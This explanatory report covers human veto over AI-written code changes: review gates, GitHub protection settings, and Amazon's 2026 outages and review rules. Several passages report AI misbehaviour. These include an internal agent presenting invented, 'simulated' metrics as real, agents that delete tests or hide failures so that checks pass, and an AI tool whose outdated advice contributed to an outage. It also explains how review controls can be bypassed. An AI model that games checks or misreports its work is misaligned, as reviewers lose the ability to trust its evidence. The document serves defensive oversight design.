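# Human veto over AI-generated software changes: approvals, logs and security scans

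## What does it mean to hold a veto over AI-generated changes?

Software companies have long had a second person read code changes before customers receive them. A human veto extends that practice to code that an AI system wrote. A named person can stop a change, and it cannot proceed until that person withdraws the objection or an authorized person formally overrules it.

The need for a veto has grown as AI coding tools have come to do more. Early coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs commands over many steps towards a goal set by a person. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software vendor JFrog, describes agents that also open proposals for review, choose the outside packages a program depends on, interpret failed tests and change the infrastructure that runs the software.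 The broader term AI-assisted change covers all of this, along with changes a person makes on an AI system's advice.

### A refund rule on its way to customers

In a hypothetical example, an online shop automatically pays refunds of up to €50 and sends larger ones to a clerk. The support team wants to raise the limit to €100, and an engineer passes the request to a coding agent.

The agent searches the code, finds the refund rules and drafts a plan. It also asks permission to query the payments database to find out how large past refunds were. That database is part of production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. The engineer can reject the query or the whole plan before the agent acts, which is the earliest point at which anyone can veto the change.

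Suppose the engineer gives the agent a copy of the data instead. The agent rewrites the rule, adds tests and opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that the platform holds for checks and review. Automated tests run the new code on sample orders and compare the results with the expected ones. A security scan checks the code for known patterns of weakness and its packages against lists of published vulnerabilities. A test or scan that the team has made a condition for going further is called a required check. A reviewer then reads the changed lines and approves or refuses the merge, which adds the changes to the main version of the code.

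Deployment makes a version of the software available to customers. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, so whoever approves the merge also approves the release. On other teams, a person decides whether to release. Teams can also release in stages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* mentions two ways Google does this: canarying, in which a small share of users gets the new version first, and feature flags, switches that turn a behaviour on or off without another deployment.

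After the release, the team monitors error rates and how much the shop pays out in refunds. If the numbers look wrong, an engineer can still veto the change by rolling the software back to the earlier version.

A gate is a point that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. Companies usually put gates at merge and deployment, because the change has to go through a platform they control at those points. The conditions may be required checks, a person's approval, or both.

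### What a refusal can still prevent

Suppose the agent made a mistake. The old code added up all the refund requests on an order before it compared the sum with the limit. The new code compares each request separately. A customer who returns a €300 order in four requests of €75 gets the full refund without any clerk seeing the case.

| Where a person refuses | What the refusal still prevents | What it comes too late for |
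|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | The edit, and any damage from the agent's own commands | Nothing, but there is no code to judge yet |
| At merge | The faulty rule entering the version that other engineers build on | Commands that the agent ran while it worked |
| At deployment | Any wrong refund to a customer | Work that colleagues have since built on the merged rule |
| After release, by rollback | Further wrong refunds | Money that the shop has already paid |

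Refusing a change at the earliest stage prevents the most harm, but the reviewer has the least information then. A plan to "raise the automatic limit to €100" doesn't show the mistake, so an engineer who approved it would not have been careless. At merge, a reviewer can read the faulty lines. The refund totals later provide excellent evidence of the problem, but by then the shop has already lost the money.

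Kainan and Hershman come close to putting all the effort into one of these points. They want the decision to accept, reject or escalate a change to be made on the delivery platform, at merge, release or deployment. They grant that a team can also refuse an agent's actions while it works. A small program called a hook can block a class of commands before they run, and an allow-list can restrict which models and servers the agent may use. But these controls are part of the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, so they sit within the blast radius, the range of users, systems or records that a faulty change or a misbehaving agent can harm. If a session never loaded the rule, the agent still produces its change, and nothing in the change shows that the rule was missing. JFrog sells software for the delivery stage, and the paper sets out a design without reporting it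 in operation, but the reasoning about where the controls sit holds up regardless of any commercial interest.

The early refusal is still necessary, though. Rejecting the refund rule at merge does not undo a command that the agent has already run on the payments database. An agent with access to production needs a control on its actions as well as its code, and that control can operate during the work as well as before it. In Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, an October 2026 interview, Google's chief executive named real-time monitoring of models as a safeguard, alongside training them to behave, so that people can intervene when they see unexpected behaviour.

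Rollback is weak in a different way because it restores the old code without undoing what the new code has already done. The shop can return to the old refund rule in minutes and still have to ask customers to return refunds that the new rule paid out. If the new version has stored orders in a format that the old one cannot read, the rollback itself may fail. Rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault, and four refunds of €75 look like ordinary business. Finally, it works as a veto only if the change stays out. If the faulty rule remains in the main version and the next automatic deployment releases it again, the rollback has only delayed the change by a few hours.

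### Objections that do not stop anything

A reviewer of the refund rule might leave a comment asking, "Does this cover split orders?" If the author can merge without answering, the reviewer has no veto, regardless of the reviewer's seniority or the quality of the question. A message in the team's chat announcing that the new rule went live at noon is a notification, which informs its readers but gives them no power to block the change. If a security specialist advises the release manager to wait, that is a recommendation, and the release manager holds the veto.

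The difference between an objection and a veto is easy to miss on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, where reviewers use the same form to comment, approve or request changes. Whether a request for changes blocks the merge depends on the repository's settings, especially branch protection, which blocks merges into a named version of the code until the required reviews and checks have passed.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. A reviewer can stop a change whether it needs approval to ship or ships at five o'clock unless someone objects. But if the reviewer is ill or in meetings, the change waits under the first rule and ships under the second, so the second requires the reviewer to be alert every time.

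A veto can be overruled and still be meaningful, as long as the overruling is formal. Teams sometimes grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision to let a change through despite a failed check or an open finding. If an administrator quietly switches off the check instead, the change also gets through, but there is no recorded decision that anyone can question later.

A rejected pull request does not always mean that someone used a veto. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on manual inspection of 717 pull requests from coding agents, distinguishes agent failures from rejections caused by the project's workflow and rejections with no documented reason. Merges are also ambiguous, since some pull requests were merged only after reviewers gave feedback or added their own corrections. A company that counts merges and rejections therefore learns little about how often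 its engineers refused a change, and even less about their reasons.

### Who may say yes

Most companies that take the veto seriously also require separation of duties, which means the person who makes a change cannot be its only approver. This rule guards against fraud and against mistakes that people overlook in their own work.

Coding agents make it unclear who the author is. If an engineer asks an agent to write the refund rule, and the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the engineer can approve it from theirs. The platform then shows two accounts, but only one person was involved, and that person wanted the change. Similarly, a sample record in Kainan and Hershman's paper describes a change with a human in the loop, but lists the same login as both the accountable owner and the human reviewer. Their format requires an owner but not a reviewer.

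The approver may not be a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of merge approvals at a financial-technology startup, cites a September 2026 GitHub notice headed "Copilot code review can now approve pull requests". Copilot is GitHub's AI assistant. A second AI system may well catch the first one's errors, but a company that promises its customers human approval has to check that its rules require a human approver.

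When a human holds the veto, it is often a senior engineer. Who should approve which changes drew wide attention after Amazon's retail outages of March 2026, but the case for seniority is older. Much of what can go wrong with a change lies outside the lines that changed. Someone who has worked on the shop's systems for years may know that the accounting software reads the refund limit from the same file, or remember the winter when a group of customers split their claims to stay under it. Both facts could be missing from the pull request, so a newer colleague could read every line carefully and approve the change without knowing either.

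Senior reviewers have no more hours in the day than anyone else. Futurism's *While Google's CEO Pumps Up AI, Its Actual Employees Are Disgusted by It* relays a Google employee's account that AI has relieved the bottleneck in writing code and moved it elsewhere, including to delays in human review. The source is one anonymous employee, but the mechanism is plain enough, because only a few people know a given system best and agents can produce proposals for all of them at once.

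Seniority does not make a reviewer independent either. The senior engineer may have written the agent's instructions, promised the support team the refund rule by Friday, or report to the manager who did. Knowing the system well can even make a reviewer less independent, because the person who knows the refund code best is often the person who wanted it changed.

### The agent also writes the evidence

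Reviewers rarely rerun everything by hand. They decide whether to merge a change based on test results, a scan report and a written summary, all of which agents now produce or help produce. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, draws on 1,110 open-ended survey answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI tools affected their work. The answers focused mainly on writing code, looking for information, code review and testing.

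The refund rule shows the problem with this. The agent applied the limit to each request and wrote its tests on the same assumption, with one request per order, so they all pass. The security scan finds nothing because the code applies the wrong business rule but contains no known weakness. The summary describes a change that "raises the automatic refund limit to €100", which is accurate but incomplete. All three documents reassure the reviewer, although the test results and the summary repeat the same misreading.

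Sometimes the evidence is false. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes an image from an internal message board in which an employee asks Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, where the metrics in a report came from. The tool replied that the figures were "simulated by the secondary sub-agent rather than extracted from live production systems". The screenshot, which colleagues shared as a joke, shows how this can happen but not how often. One agent delegated to another, which returned invented numbers, and those numbers stayed in the report until a person asked about them.

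A reviewer can ask a human author what they meant by a change and why they made it. Kainan and Hershman point out that once an agent's session ends, there is no such colleague to ask. The person who instructed the agent may still be available, but may never have read the code closely. Practitioners seem to have adjusted their stated standards to this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. Before approving an AI-written request, they placed more importance on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations, and they were more likely to withhold approval while they remained uncertain. These are self-reports, which are likely to overstate how carefully people review.

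### What Google's 75% counts

In April, Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and that this code is "approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 25% in October 2024.

The announcement does not explain what Google counts, and the definition can change the figure considerably. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) used an older definition. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, excluding pasted text. By that measure, AI accounted for 50% in June 2024, four months before the company gave a figure of 25%. Unless the share halved in those four months, the two figures measure different things, and the 75% could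 be based on either method or a newer one. Comparisons between companies are even weaker. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* compares Google's figure with a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code, but his statement covered only some projects.

How much of a veto engineers hold depends on what Pichai meant by "approved". It could mean that an engineer pressed a key to accept a suggestion. Chandra and Tabachnyk used "acceptance" in that sense, and reported that engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second. It could also mean that the engineer who directed an agent read the result and submitted it, or that a second engineer reviewed the change before merge. Only the last of these satisfies separation of duties. The Decoder's report used the word "reviewed", which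 suggests more than Pichai wrote. None of the published figures gives the number of changes that engineers refused, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the veto works or engineers approve changes out of habit.

By October 2026, Pichai himself was calling the percentage "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that he instead cited the four weeks after Google gave its engineers the Gemini 4 Argon model, when they submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third.

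Fewer rollbacks would be good news, and rollbacks reflect what customers experience more closely than a share of characters does. But four weeks is a short time, and Mint notes that the figures do not isolate the effect of AI. A rollback count also includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to reverse. The shop's split refunds, for example, would not be counted until someone added up the orders.

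## What did Amazon change after its retail outages of March 2026?

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March 2026, and the press reported two rules that the company had adopted in response. Under the first, which Amazon denies exists, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Under the second, every change to the most important retail systems needed two reviewers for 90 days, whether a person or an AI system had written the code. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked internal documents and Amazon's own statements, which conflict in places.

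### Two outages in one week

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that the incident caused about 1.6 million website errors and nearly 120,000 lost orders worldwide. Amazon's internal review identified Q, its AI coding assistant, as one of the primary contributors, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Neither outlet explains what Q did.

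The failure on 5 March lost Amazon 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March. Orders across its North American marketplaces fell by 99%, though The Indian Express gives that figure for the US alone. In the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours on 5 March. The Indian Express gives six hours as the length of the 2 March outage instead, but Amazon would surely have lost more than 120,000 orders if nobody could check out for that long.

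The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Amazon publicly attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". According to the internal documents, someone had made a change to production without going through the company's formal process for documenting and approving changes. One authorised operator could do this alone, and there was no automated validation, in which a program checks a change before it takes effect, for instance to see whether a new value is within the permitted range.

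"Authorised" here means that the operator had permission to change the system, not that a second person had agreed to this particular change. In the online shop with the refund rule, the equivalent would be an engineer who can edit the refund limit directly in the live system. Even if the shop has an excellent review process for pull requests, this engineer never has to open one, so no reviewer gets the chance to refuse the edit. The same seems to have happened at Amazon on 5 March. No reviewer there used the veto badly, because the change never reached anyone who could use it.

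None of the reports attributes this larger outage to AI. The AI tool appears only in the account of the smaller outage, on 2 March. Roytburg counts four high-severity incidents that week, and the press has not described the others in comparable detail.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shop, asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting on Tuesday 10 March. The Financial Times saw his email and a briefing note. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", and listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI that still lacked settled best practices and safeguards. According to the newspaper's report on the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had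 ordinary code review, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out, so the change was to add a separate approval for work done with AI.

Amazon said in a statement on its website that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were "false". It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior engineers to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

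The wording may explain part of the confusion. The Financial Times report circulated in two versions. In one, engineers "will now require" the sign-off, and in the other they "require" it. The second version could describe a rule Amazon already had, which would be compatible with a denial of *new* requirements. But the answer Rogelberg received rules out an old requirement as well as a new one. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, but Amazon doesn't list them.

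Another possibility is that the rule was in a draft and never took effect. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times viewed two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. If Treadwell's team was still editing its account of the causes, it may have been editing the rule too, though no source confirms this. The newspaper saw a document and the company knows its own procedures, so an outsider would need to see either the note or the settings of the tools that Amazon's engineers use to settle the matter.

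The accounts of the causes conflict less than they appear to, because AI-assisted changes include those that a person makes on an AI tool's advice. "Gen-AI assisted changes" could therefore have contributed to the incidents even if none of them involved AI-written code. Amazon does not date the incident involving the wiki, but it was probably the 2 March outage, since the internal review named Q as a contributor to that one.

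Amazon went further and said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This is hard to accept as it stands, because by Amazon's own account the engineer who made the error was following an AI tool's advice. Weak containment explains why the mistake reached so many customers, and a mistake from any source could have spread the same way, but it doesn't explain why the engineer made it.

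Other writers have since treated the disputed rule as fact. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, states that Amazon introduced additional senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, without mentioning Amazon's denial. It recommends senior review of such changes when they affect revenue, compliance or customers. That may still be good advice, but Amazon's experience is not evidence for it if Amazon never adopted the rule.

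### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

The evidence for the second set of rules is stronger. Business Insider obtained internal documents about a 90-day "code safety reset", and CNBC obtained documents with the same central phrase. According to NDTV, Treadwell wrote that temporary safety practices would add "controlled friction to changes in the most important parts of the Retail experience".

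Friction here means extra steps that deliberately slow a change down. Amazon controlled it by limiting both its reach and its duration. The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that can directly affect customers, and left the rest of the company's software alone. NDTV and The Indian Express describe these requirements:

- Engineers had to get two other people to review their work before making a change.
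- They had to use an internal tool for documenting and approving the change.
- They also had to use an automated system that applies Amazon's central rules for reliability.
- The owners of the 335 systems, along with their directors and vice-presidents, had to audit all changes to production code in their parts of the company.

The first two requirements give people the chance to refuse a change and leave a record of what they approved. The third works like a required check. An audit of all change activity can also reveal changes that bypassed the approval process, as the operator's did on 5 March, which a director who reads only approved changes will never learn about.

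Treadwell presented the extra reviews as a stopgap. At the same time, Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions", including "deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard always gives the same answer for the same change. It might, for example, block any change that would reach all customers at once. An agentic safeguard is an AI system that looks for problems in the change. It may notice a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may also judge the same change differently a second time. It is unclear from the reports whether people would still make the final decision once these safeguards were in place.

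Amazon denied reports of new requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", but this does not contradict the reset, which applied to everyone who changed a Tier-1 system, with or without AI. In its statement, Amazon mentioned only that it had "updated internal guidance" after the incident with the wiki. The company's cloud division had already taken a similar approach. According to Amazon, the division made peer review mandatory for production access after its coding tool Kiro was involved in an interruption in December 2025.

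Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant whom Rogelberg interviewed, said that AI tools produce more code faster, which can disrupt the way a company writes, checks and deploys it. He objected to "speed for its own sake", not to using AI for the work. His argument would support some friction, but even with controlled friction, an urgent repair to a Tier-1 system may have to wait for two reviewers. Research on heavy approval processes also gives little reason to assume that more signatures alone mean fewer failures.

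### Sorting changes by tool or by system

The two rules differ mainly in how they select the changes that need more scrutiny.

| | Senior sign-off, as the Financial Times reported it | 90-day reset, from Business Insider's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | All changes to about 335 critical retail systems |
| Who has to agree | A more senior engineer | Two reviewers |
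| What a company must know to apply it | Whether the author used AI, and the author's rank | Which system the change affects |
| Automated checks | None reported | Central reliability rules |
| Duration | None reported | 90 days |
| Amazon's position | Denies the requirement | Does not address it in its statement |

A company can list its critical systems and have its tools check each change against the list, but detecting whether an engineer used AI is much harder. The platform can identify a pull request that a coding agent opens from its own account. But if an engineer reads an answer in a chat window and then edits the file by hand, the pull request looks like any other. A rule that depends on AI use therefore relies on engineers to declare it, and they have a reason not to if declaring it means waiting for a senior colleague.

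The label also becomes less useful as AI spreads. If three-quarters of new code is AI-generated, as Google reports for its own, a rule for AI-assisted changes applies to most of what junior and mid-level engineers do. A small group of senior people would have to review trivial changes to internal tools alongside risky ones to the checkout. Under the reset, the number of reviews depended on how often engineers changed the 335 systems. That could still be a heavy load, because each change needed two people and the rule had no reported exception for small changes.

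Either rule needs reviewers with enough time to do the reviews. The Financial Times had earlier reported that, according to several Amazon engineers, job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes that the cuts caused more outages. If the engineers are right, both rules would have relied on people who were already busy responding to incidents.

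The sign-off rule does have one advantage, which is the reviewer's knowledge. The reports on the reset do not say that either of the two reviewers had to be senior. Two colleagues from the author's team could satisfy the requirement, and if all three learned the system from the same documentation, they may share a mistaken belief about it.

### Would either rule have prevented the outages?

If the incident with the outdated wiki was the one on 2 March, the sign-off rule would have applied only to a junior or mid-level engineer, and Amazon has not disclosed the engineer's level. A senior engineer could have acted on the same advice without approval. For the rule to apply, the engineer would also have had to say that an AI tool was involved. But an engineer might ask an assistant where the refund limit is stored, get an answer based on a two-year-old wiki page, and edit the wrong setting by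 hand without thinking of the change as AI-assisted.

If the change reached a senior reviewer, they had a fairly good chance of catching the mistake, because long experience with a system makes it easier to spot an outdated wiki page. But the reviewer still needs to know where the idea came from. A note such as "Q says the service reads this setting" gives them something to check, whereas a changed setting with no explanation may look normal.

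The reset would probably also have applied on 2 March, because delivery times at checkout affect customers directly, but Amazon has not published the list of 335 systems. It would not have required anyone to declare the use of AI. A second reviewer improves the chance that someone recognises bad advice, but less than doubles it if both reviewers rely on the same wiki. The automated rules could hardly have checked whether a parcel's delivery time was right. They might have limited how many customers received the change at first, and Amazon itself described the breadth of the impact as the real failure.

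No public report connects the change that caused the larger outage, on 5 March, to AI. On that evidence, the sign-off rule would not have prevented the outage even if every engineer had followed it.

The reset covers that kind of change, but requiring two reviewers would not have been enough. Amazon already had a formal approval process, and the operator was able to act without it, so a second reviewer could have been bypassed too. The system itself needs to block any change that has no approved record. The reports state only that engineers had to use the approval tool and the automated checks, not whether Amazon removed the access that let one person act alone. If it did not, a hurried engineer could still have ignored the two-reviewer rule, and audits would have revealed this only afterwards.

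It can make sense to leave such a route open, because an engineer may need to switch something off at once during an outage, with no time to find two colleagues. But the shop could let that engineer disable automatic refunds in an emergency and still require a review before they raise the refund limit.

On this evidence, sorting changes by system is the better starting point. It covers both outages and does not rely on people to remember and honestly report which tools they used. A company could easily add the sign-off rule's advantage by requiring one of the two reviewers on a critical system to be a senior engineer from outside the author's team, and by asking authors to name the source of any advice they relied on.

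### What happened when the 90 days ended

If Amazon counted from the meeting on 10 March, the reset ended on 8 June. There appears to be no public account of what happened next. Amazon may have let the rules lapse, extended them, or replaced them with the durable safeguards that Treadwell promised. There are also no public figures on how many changes the reviewers refused, how long engineers waited, or whether the 335 systems failed less often.

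Even if Amazon had few outages that spring, it would have been hard to tell whether the reset was the reason. Engineers tend to be more careful after a week of serious outages, whatever the rules are. A company that slows down changes may also make fewer of them, and so have fewer failures even if its reviewers catch no faults. To judge the reset, Amazon would have to compare the share of changes that caused incidents before, during and after the 90 days, and look at what the reviewers had objected to.

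Amazon's later guidance concerns a different problem, how to judge engineers' work. On 27 October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to the company's software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Its signatories expect AI to be at the centre of software engineering, but want the company to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. They call measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", and warn that these can do harm when they become targets.

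Signs of that harm had appeared in the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* cites reports from May that employees were using AI unnecessarily to raise their internal usage scores. Some reportedly used MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code. No report connects MeshClaw to the 335 critical systems. But if the reset ran for its full term, Amazon was slowing changes to those systems in the same weeks that some employees felt pressure to use AI for its own sake.

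The memo's warning about counting reviews also applies to the reset. Requiring two reviewers will raise the number of completed reviews in the first week, even if both reviewers approve every change.

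## How is a veto built into code repositories and release pipelines?

Amazon's formal approval process did not stop an operator from acting without approval. A code-hosting platform can enforce a review rule by rejecting any merge that breaks it. A release pipeline, the chain of automated jobs that carries merged code to production, can enforce the rule by pausing until someone approves.

Administrators can turn a written policy into GitHub settings almost line by line. For example, in *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency tells its software teams to require at least one approval, cancel approvals when new code arrives, and require approval of the most recent push (the latest code sent to the platform). Each instruction has a matching setting.

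The settings come in two formats, branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. Both attach conditions to a branch, such as the shared version of the code, usually called main. Several rulesets can apply to a branch at once, but only one branch protection rule can. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a branch protection rule exempts administrators unless someone extends it to them. A ruleset instead has a bypass list of those who may ignore it.

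### Approvals and objections

A ruleset can require every change to main to go through a pull request. It must also require a number of approvals, because a pull request alone doesn't make anyone read the change. Only approvals from people with write permission, who can change the code themselves, count towards that number. An administrator can let approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer count as well, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), but this is off by default.

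A reviewer who withholds approval can hold up a change only until enough colleagues approve it. Choosing "Request changes" is a stronger block because, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the pull request can't merge until that reviewer approves it. But according to *About protected branches*, this applies only to reviewers with administrator permissions, which many senior engineers don't have. A team that relies on those engineers' objections should test this by requesting changes on a trial pull request from a non-administrator account and seeing whether the merge fails.

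Even an objection that blocks the merge may be easy to remove. By default, anyone with write permission can dismiss it, and that can include the engineer who wants the change. According to GitHub's *Dismissing a pull request review*, the person types a reason and the objection becomes an ordinary comment. The reason stays on record, but overruling the reviewer this way requires no special authority.

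An administrator can allow only named people or teams to dismiss reviews. GitHub (2017) introduced this limit for branch protection, but rulesets gained it only in July 2026, with GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, recommends the limit, but its *review_dismissal_allowed* rates the lack of one as low in severity. The main risk it describes is that a team may lose or forget useful comments. The problem is much more serious for a company that promises a veto, because without the limit people outside the named group can dismiss a senior engineer's refusal.

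### Code owners

Requiring two approvals doesn't ensure that either reviewer knows the system, so a repository can also require approval from a code owner. A CODEOWNERS file lists parts of the code and the people or teams responsible for each. With code-owner review switched on, a pull request that changes the refund code needs approval from one of its owners, but a change to the help pages doesn't need theirs. This lets a company use its senior engineers' knowledge without sending them every change.

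Small errors in the file can remove this protection. The last matching line takes precedence, so a broad entry near the bottom can override a specific one above it. If an entry names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write permission, GitHub assigns no owner. It also skips any line with invalid syntax.

An agent can't avoid review by editing the CODEOWNERS file in its own pull request, because GitHub reads the version already on main. But if a reviewer overlooks the edit and it is merged, GitHub applies the new list of owners to later pull requests. GitHub's *About code owners* therefore recommends assigning an owner to the CODEOWNERS file itself.

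One owner's approval is enough, even if the line names several people. A company that wants both the payments and security teams to approve a change needs another ruleset option, which can require a set number of approvals from each of up to 15 teams when certain files change. If an administrator sets a team's number to zero, GitHub only notifies the team.

### Checks and later changes

Branch protection accepts a required check that the platform skipped or marked as neutral, so code can be merged without passing the check. By default, anyone with write permission can also set a check's result, but an administrator can prevent this by naming the one application whose result counts.

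Even a genuine pass means little if the agent has weakened the test. *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), from the Japanese technology outlet @IT, summarises a May 2026 GitHub guide warning that agents sometimes respond to a failing check by deleting tests, skipping a step or adding a command that hides the failure. Such edits are harder to miss if the test files and the files that define automated jobs have their own code owners.

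New code can also arrive after a reviewer has approved. GitHub can store the set of changes the reviewer approved and cancel the approval if that set changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that someone could otherwise add faulty or malicious code just before the merge.

A milder setting keeps earlier approvals but requires approval of the result from someone other than the last person who pushed code. This saves time on a large pull request with many reviewers, because they don't all have to approve it again after a small correction. GitHub recommends cancelling the earlier approvals instead if a team is worried that someone might slip unapproved code into an approved request.

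Neither setting catches two pull requests that work separately but fail together. Suppose one raises the refund limit from 50 to 100, in euros, while another converts every amount in the payments code to cents. Each passes its tests, but once both merge, the limit is 100 cents, or €1. A merge queue prevents this by testing each pull request on a temporary branch together with main and everything ahead of it in the queue. A test that expects an automatic refund of €80 would fail there, and GitHub would remove the second pull request from the queue.

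GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes an option that makes the queue less strict. Administrators can let a pull request that failed its checks merge as part of a group, as long as the last pull request in the group passes. This helps when tests fail at random, but a later change can then hide an earlier fault.

A person can also take a pull request out of the queue. This is useful for a quick pause, but a colleague with write access can put it back, so anyone who wants to refuse the pull request should also request changes.

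### Holding back the release

In GitHub, an environment is a place where software runs, such as a test system or production. An administrator can protect an environment with conditions, such as a reviewer's approval, and a job cannot deploy there until it meets them. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that approval is enforced by keeping the environment's stored passwords and keys from the job until a reviewer approves. However, a job can deploy without approval if it uses a copy of the production password stored elsewhere.

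The administrator can name up to six people or teams as approvers. Approvers need only read access to the code, so a release manager can stop a deployment without being able to change the software. The setting cannot require more than one approval. If an approver rejects the job, the run fails.

A separate option stops people from approving deployments that they started. Before GitHub added it in October 2023, anyone on the list of approvers could start a deployment and approve it themselves, as GitHub's *Actions* (2023) acknowledged. The option checks who started the deployment, not who wrote the code, so listed approvers can still approve their own changes if a colleague starts the deployment. A company that wants to prevent this has to choose approvers who don't write code for that service.

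A wait timer delays a deployment by one minute to 30 days. If no approver is required, the change ships when the timer expires unless someone intervenes. If an approver is required, the timer still starts when the job is triggered, so an approval given after it expires releases the change immediately.

Administrators can also restrict which branches may deploy to production. If they choose "protected branches only" but the repository has no branch protection rules, every branch can deploy. Naming main as the allowed branch avoids this.

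Many small companies can't use all of these controls. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required approvers and wait timers for deployments work only in public repositories. A company on the Team plan that keeps its code private can require a second person to approve a merge, but it can't use these settings to require one for a release. It has to either treat the merge as its last human check or handle release approval in another tool.

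### A configuration for a payments service

The online shop from the refund example could protect its payments service as follows.

| The shop's written rule | Setting on GitHub |
|---|---|
| Two people besides the requester agree to every change | Two required approvals |
| A senior payments engineer agrees to changes in the refund code | Code-owner review by the senior payments team |
| Nobody weakens the tests or the rules unnoticed | The same owners for test files, job definitions and CODEOWNERS |
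| Reviewers approve the code that actually merges | Cancellation of approvals after new code, plus approval of the last push by someone else |
| Only two engineering managers may overrule an objection | Restricted dismissal |
| The combined code passes its tests | Required checks from a named application, and a merge queue |
| A release manager agrees before any customer gets the change | Production environment with named approvers, no self-approval, deployments from main only |
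| A small group of customers gets the change first | A second environment for the full release, with a six-hour wait timer |

The engineer who wants the higher refund limit assigns the task to Copilot's cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. The agent creates a new branch, the only one it can push to, and opens a draft pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that automated jobs may have access to passwords and keys, so by default the tests don't run until someone with write access has looked at the agent's changes and clicked a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step, as described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), in which case the tests run sooner but on code that nobody has looked at.

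The agent cannot take the pull request out of draft, approve it or merge it. The engineer reads the code and marks the pull request as ready. GitHub requests a review from the code owners only after that step. The engineer also clicks "Approve", but the number of counted approvals stays at zero.

GitHub lets the person who asked Copilot to create a pull request approve it but, to prevent self-approval by proxy, does not count that approval towards the required number. If an engineer schedules Copilot to update packages every Monday, GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to that engineer, who cannot approve them.

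GitHub documents the rule for its own agent, so a company that uses another supplier's agent under a separate account needs to test whether the person instructing it can approve the result. If the agent works through the engineer's own account, GitHub treats the engineer as the author and refuses their approval, as it does for any author. Other accounts that the agent can use raise the same problem.

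A colleague now approves the change, giving it one approval. The senior payments engineer notices that the new code does not prevent split refunds and requests changes, which blocks the merge. The first engineer promised the support team the new limit by Friday, but isn't on the list of people who can dismiss the objection. Either the code has to change or one of the two managers has to overrule the objection and give a written reason.

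The engineer mentions Copilot in a comment and asks it to add up all requests on an order. The agent pushes a fix and a new test with four requests of €75. GitHub cancels the colleague's approval because the code has changed, but the senior engineer's objection remains in place. Someone clicks the button to run the tests again, the senior engineer checks the fix and approves, and the colleague approves a second time.

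GitHub bars the person who asked Copilot to create a pull request from giving a required approval, but doesn't state whether a reviewer who asks Copilot for a correction can still give one. The agent's commits, the recorded units of change, name that reviewer as co-author. A reviewer who dictates a correction and then approves it is partly judging their own work, so it is better for the engineer who requested the pull request to pass the correction on to Copilot.

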